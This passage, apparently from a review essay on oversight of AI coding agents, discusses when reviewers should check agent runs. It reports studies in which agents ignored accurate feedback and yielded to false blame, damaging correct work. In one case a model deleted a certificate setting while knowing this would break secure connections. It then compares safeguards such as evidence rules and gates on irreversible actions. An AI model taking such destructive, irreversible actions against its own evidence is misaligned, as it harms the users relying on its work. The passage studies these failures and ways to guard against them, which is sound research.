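People also find it hard to decide when to intervene. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators marked where they would have intervened in a coding run of 56 actions. The agent struggled for much of the run but eventually fixed the bug. One annotator initially asked for clarification at 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

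### Ignoring good advice and obeying bad advice

A correct warning at the right time can still fail because the agent doesn't act on it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often fail to use accurate feedback from outside. Its experiments ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence, its familiarity with the material and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the model samples its answers helped only modestly. The paper suggests training models to use feedback, but doesn't fully explain why they often don't.

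Agents can also give in to wrong complaints. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct but a later message blamed it for a problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent couldn't access the facts that would disprove the complaint. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

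Across 14 recent models in Claude Code, the agent damaged its own correct work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the setting even though it had found that no replacement certificate existed and that the deletion would cut off secure connections.

Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the damaging change, while stronger ones more often found the evidence that their work was right and damaged it anyway. The damage rate also differed between coding harnesses, with Grok-4.5 damaging correct work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode.

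Agents made less use of the evidence for work they had just finished and tested than for work they had taken over from an earlier session. However, average damage was slightly lower for the new work, so these results don't show that it was at greater risk overall.

Most of these complaints came from simulated colleagues or project files, but a false alarm from a reviewer puts the agent in a similar position. If agents resist accurate corrections, the recovery rate falls, and if they give in to false ones, the disruption rate rises. In either case, the agent has to fail more often for a check to be worthwhile.

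Mao and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was an evidence rule, which instructed the agent not to delete or reverse verified work without new evidence it could check in its workspace. The second was a gate in the harness that blocked irreversible changes until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the change. They also tried a version of the gate that switched on only when the recent conversation suggested the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence. The table combines results for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses.

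| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent accepted the blame | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible changes | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate that switches on after warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The evidence rule was best at stopping agents from accepting blame, while the gates prevented slightly more damage. An instruction alone achieved most of the benefit and is easy to add. But every complaint in the test was false, and the agent could never find evidence to settle it. An agent that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't show how often these safeguards would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

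### Before irreversible actions, at milestones and at the end

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes three points at which a check can happen. A check before the run can reject a bad plan before it has any effect, but only if the full plan exists. A check on each action can handle plans the agent makes as it goes, but it can't assess actions the agent hasn't yet proposed. A check after the run can cover everything the agent did, but it comes too late to prevent harm done during the run.

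The main reason to check before an irreversible action is that an agent can't go back to an earlier step once it has emailed a customer or deleted the only copy of a file. Checking only before such actions can also do fairly little harm to sound runs, because there are few chances for a false alarm, and one may only delay the run while someone confirms the action. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, checking every step would interrupt most sound 28-step runs, while checking only two irreversible actions would interrupt about 10%.

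A check before irreversible actions needs a list of which actions count as irreversible, and its reviewer needs something to check those actions against. For example, before a coding agent's changes to a billing system go live, the reviewer could test them on an invoice with two discount codes.

The evidence for checks at milestones is more indirect, because none of these experiments tested them. On AppWorld, help worked best in the middle of a run, but that is not necessarily a milestone. A milestone such as a finished component does give a reviewer something to test. Anthropic's application builder moved from a review at each stage to one at the end, but the model changed at the same time.

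When the harness can undo the agent's work, waiting until the end to check it has some advantages. The reviewer sees the whole run, the agent's confidence may be more informative, and the check can't interrupt the agent. VoS added an average of 8.7 points when it read finished runs and rolled them back, compared with 6.9 when it acted during the run. Most of that difference came from ALFWorld, and the two versions used different learning methods, so this is only weak evidence that later checks are better.

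None of these studies directly tests the timing of checks. A direct test would keep the reviewer, the evidence and the number of checks the same, and vary only when the checks happen. It would compare checks before irreversible actions, at milestones and at the end, and include many runs that would have succeeded without a check. The every-step experiment comes closest, but it used simulated tasks that the researchers could rewind, so it could not measure the harm from catching a mistake too late.
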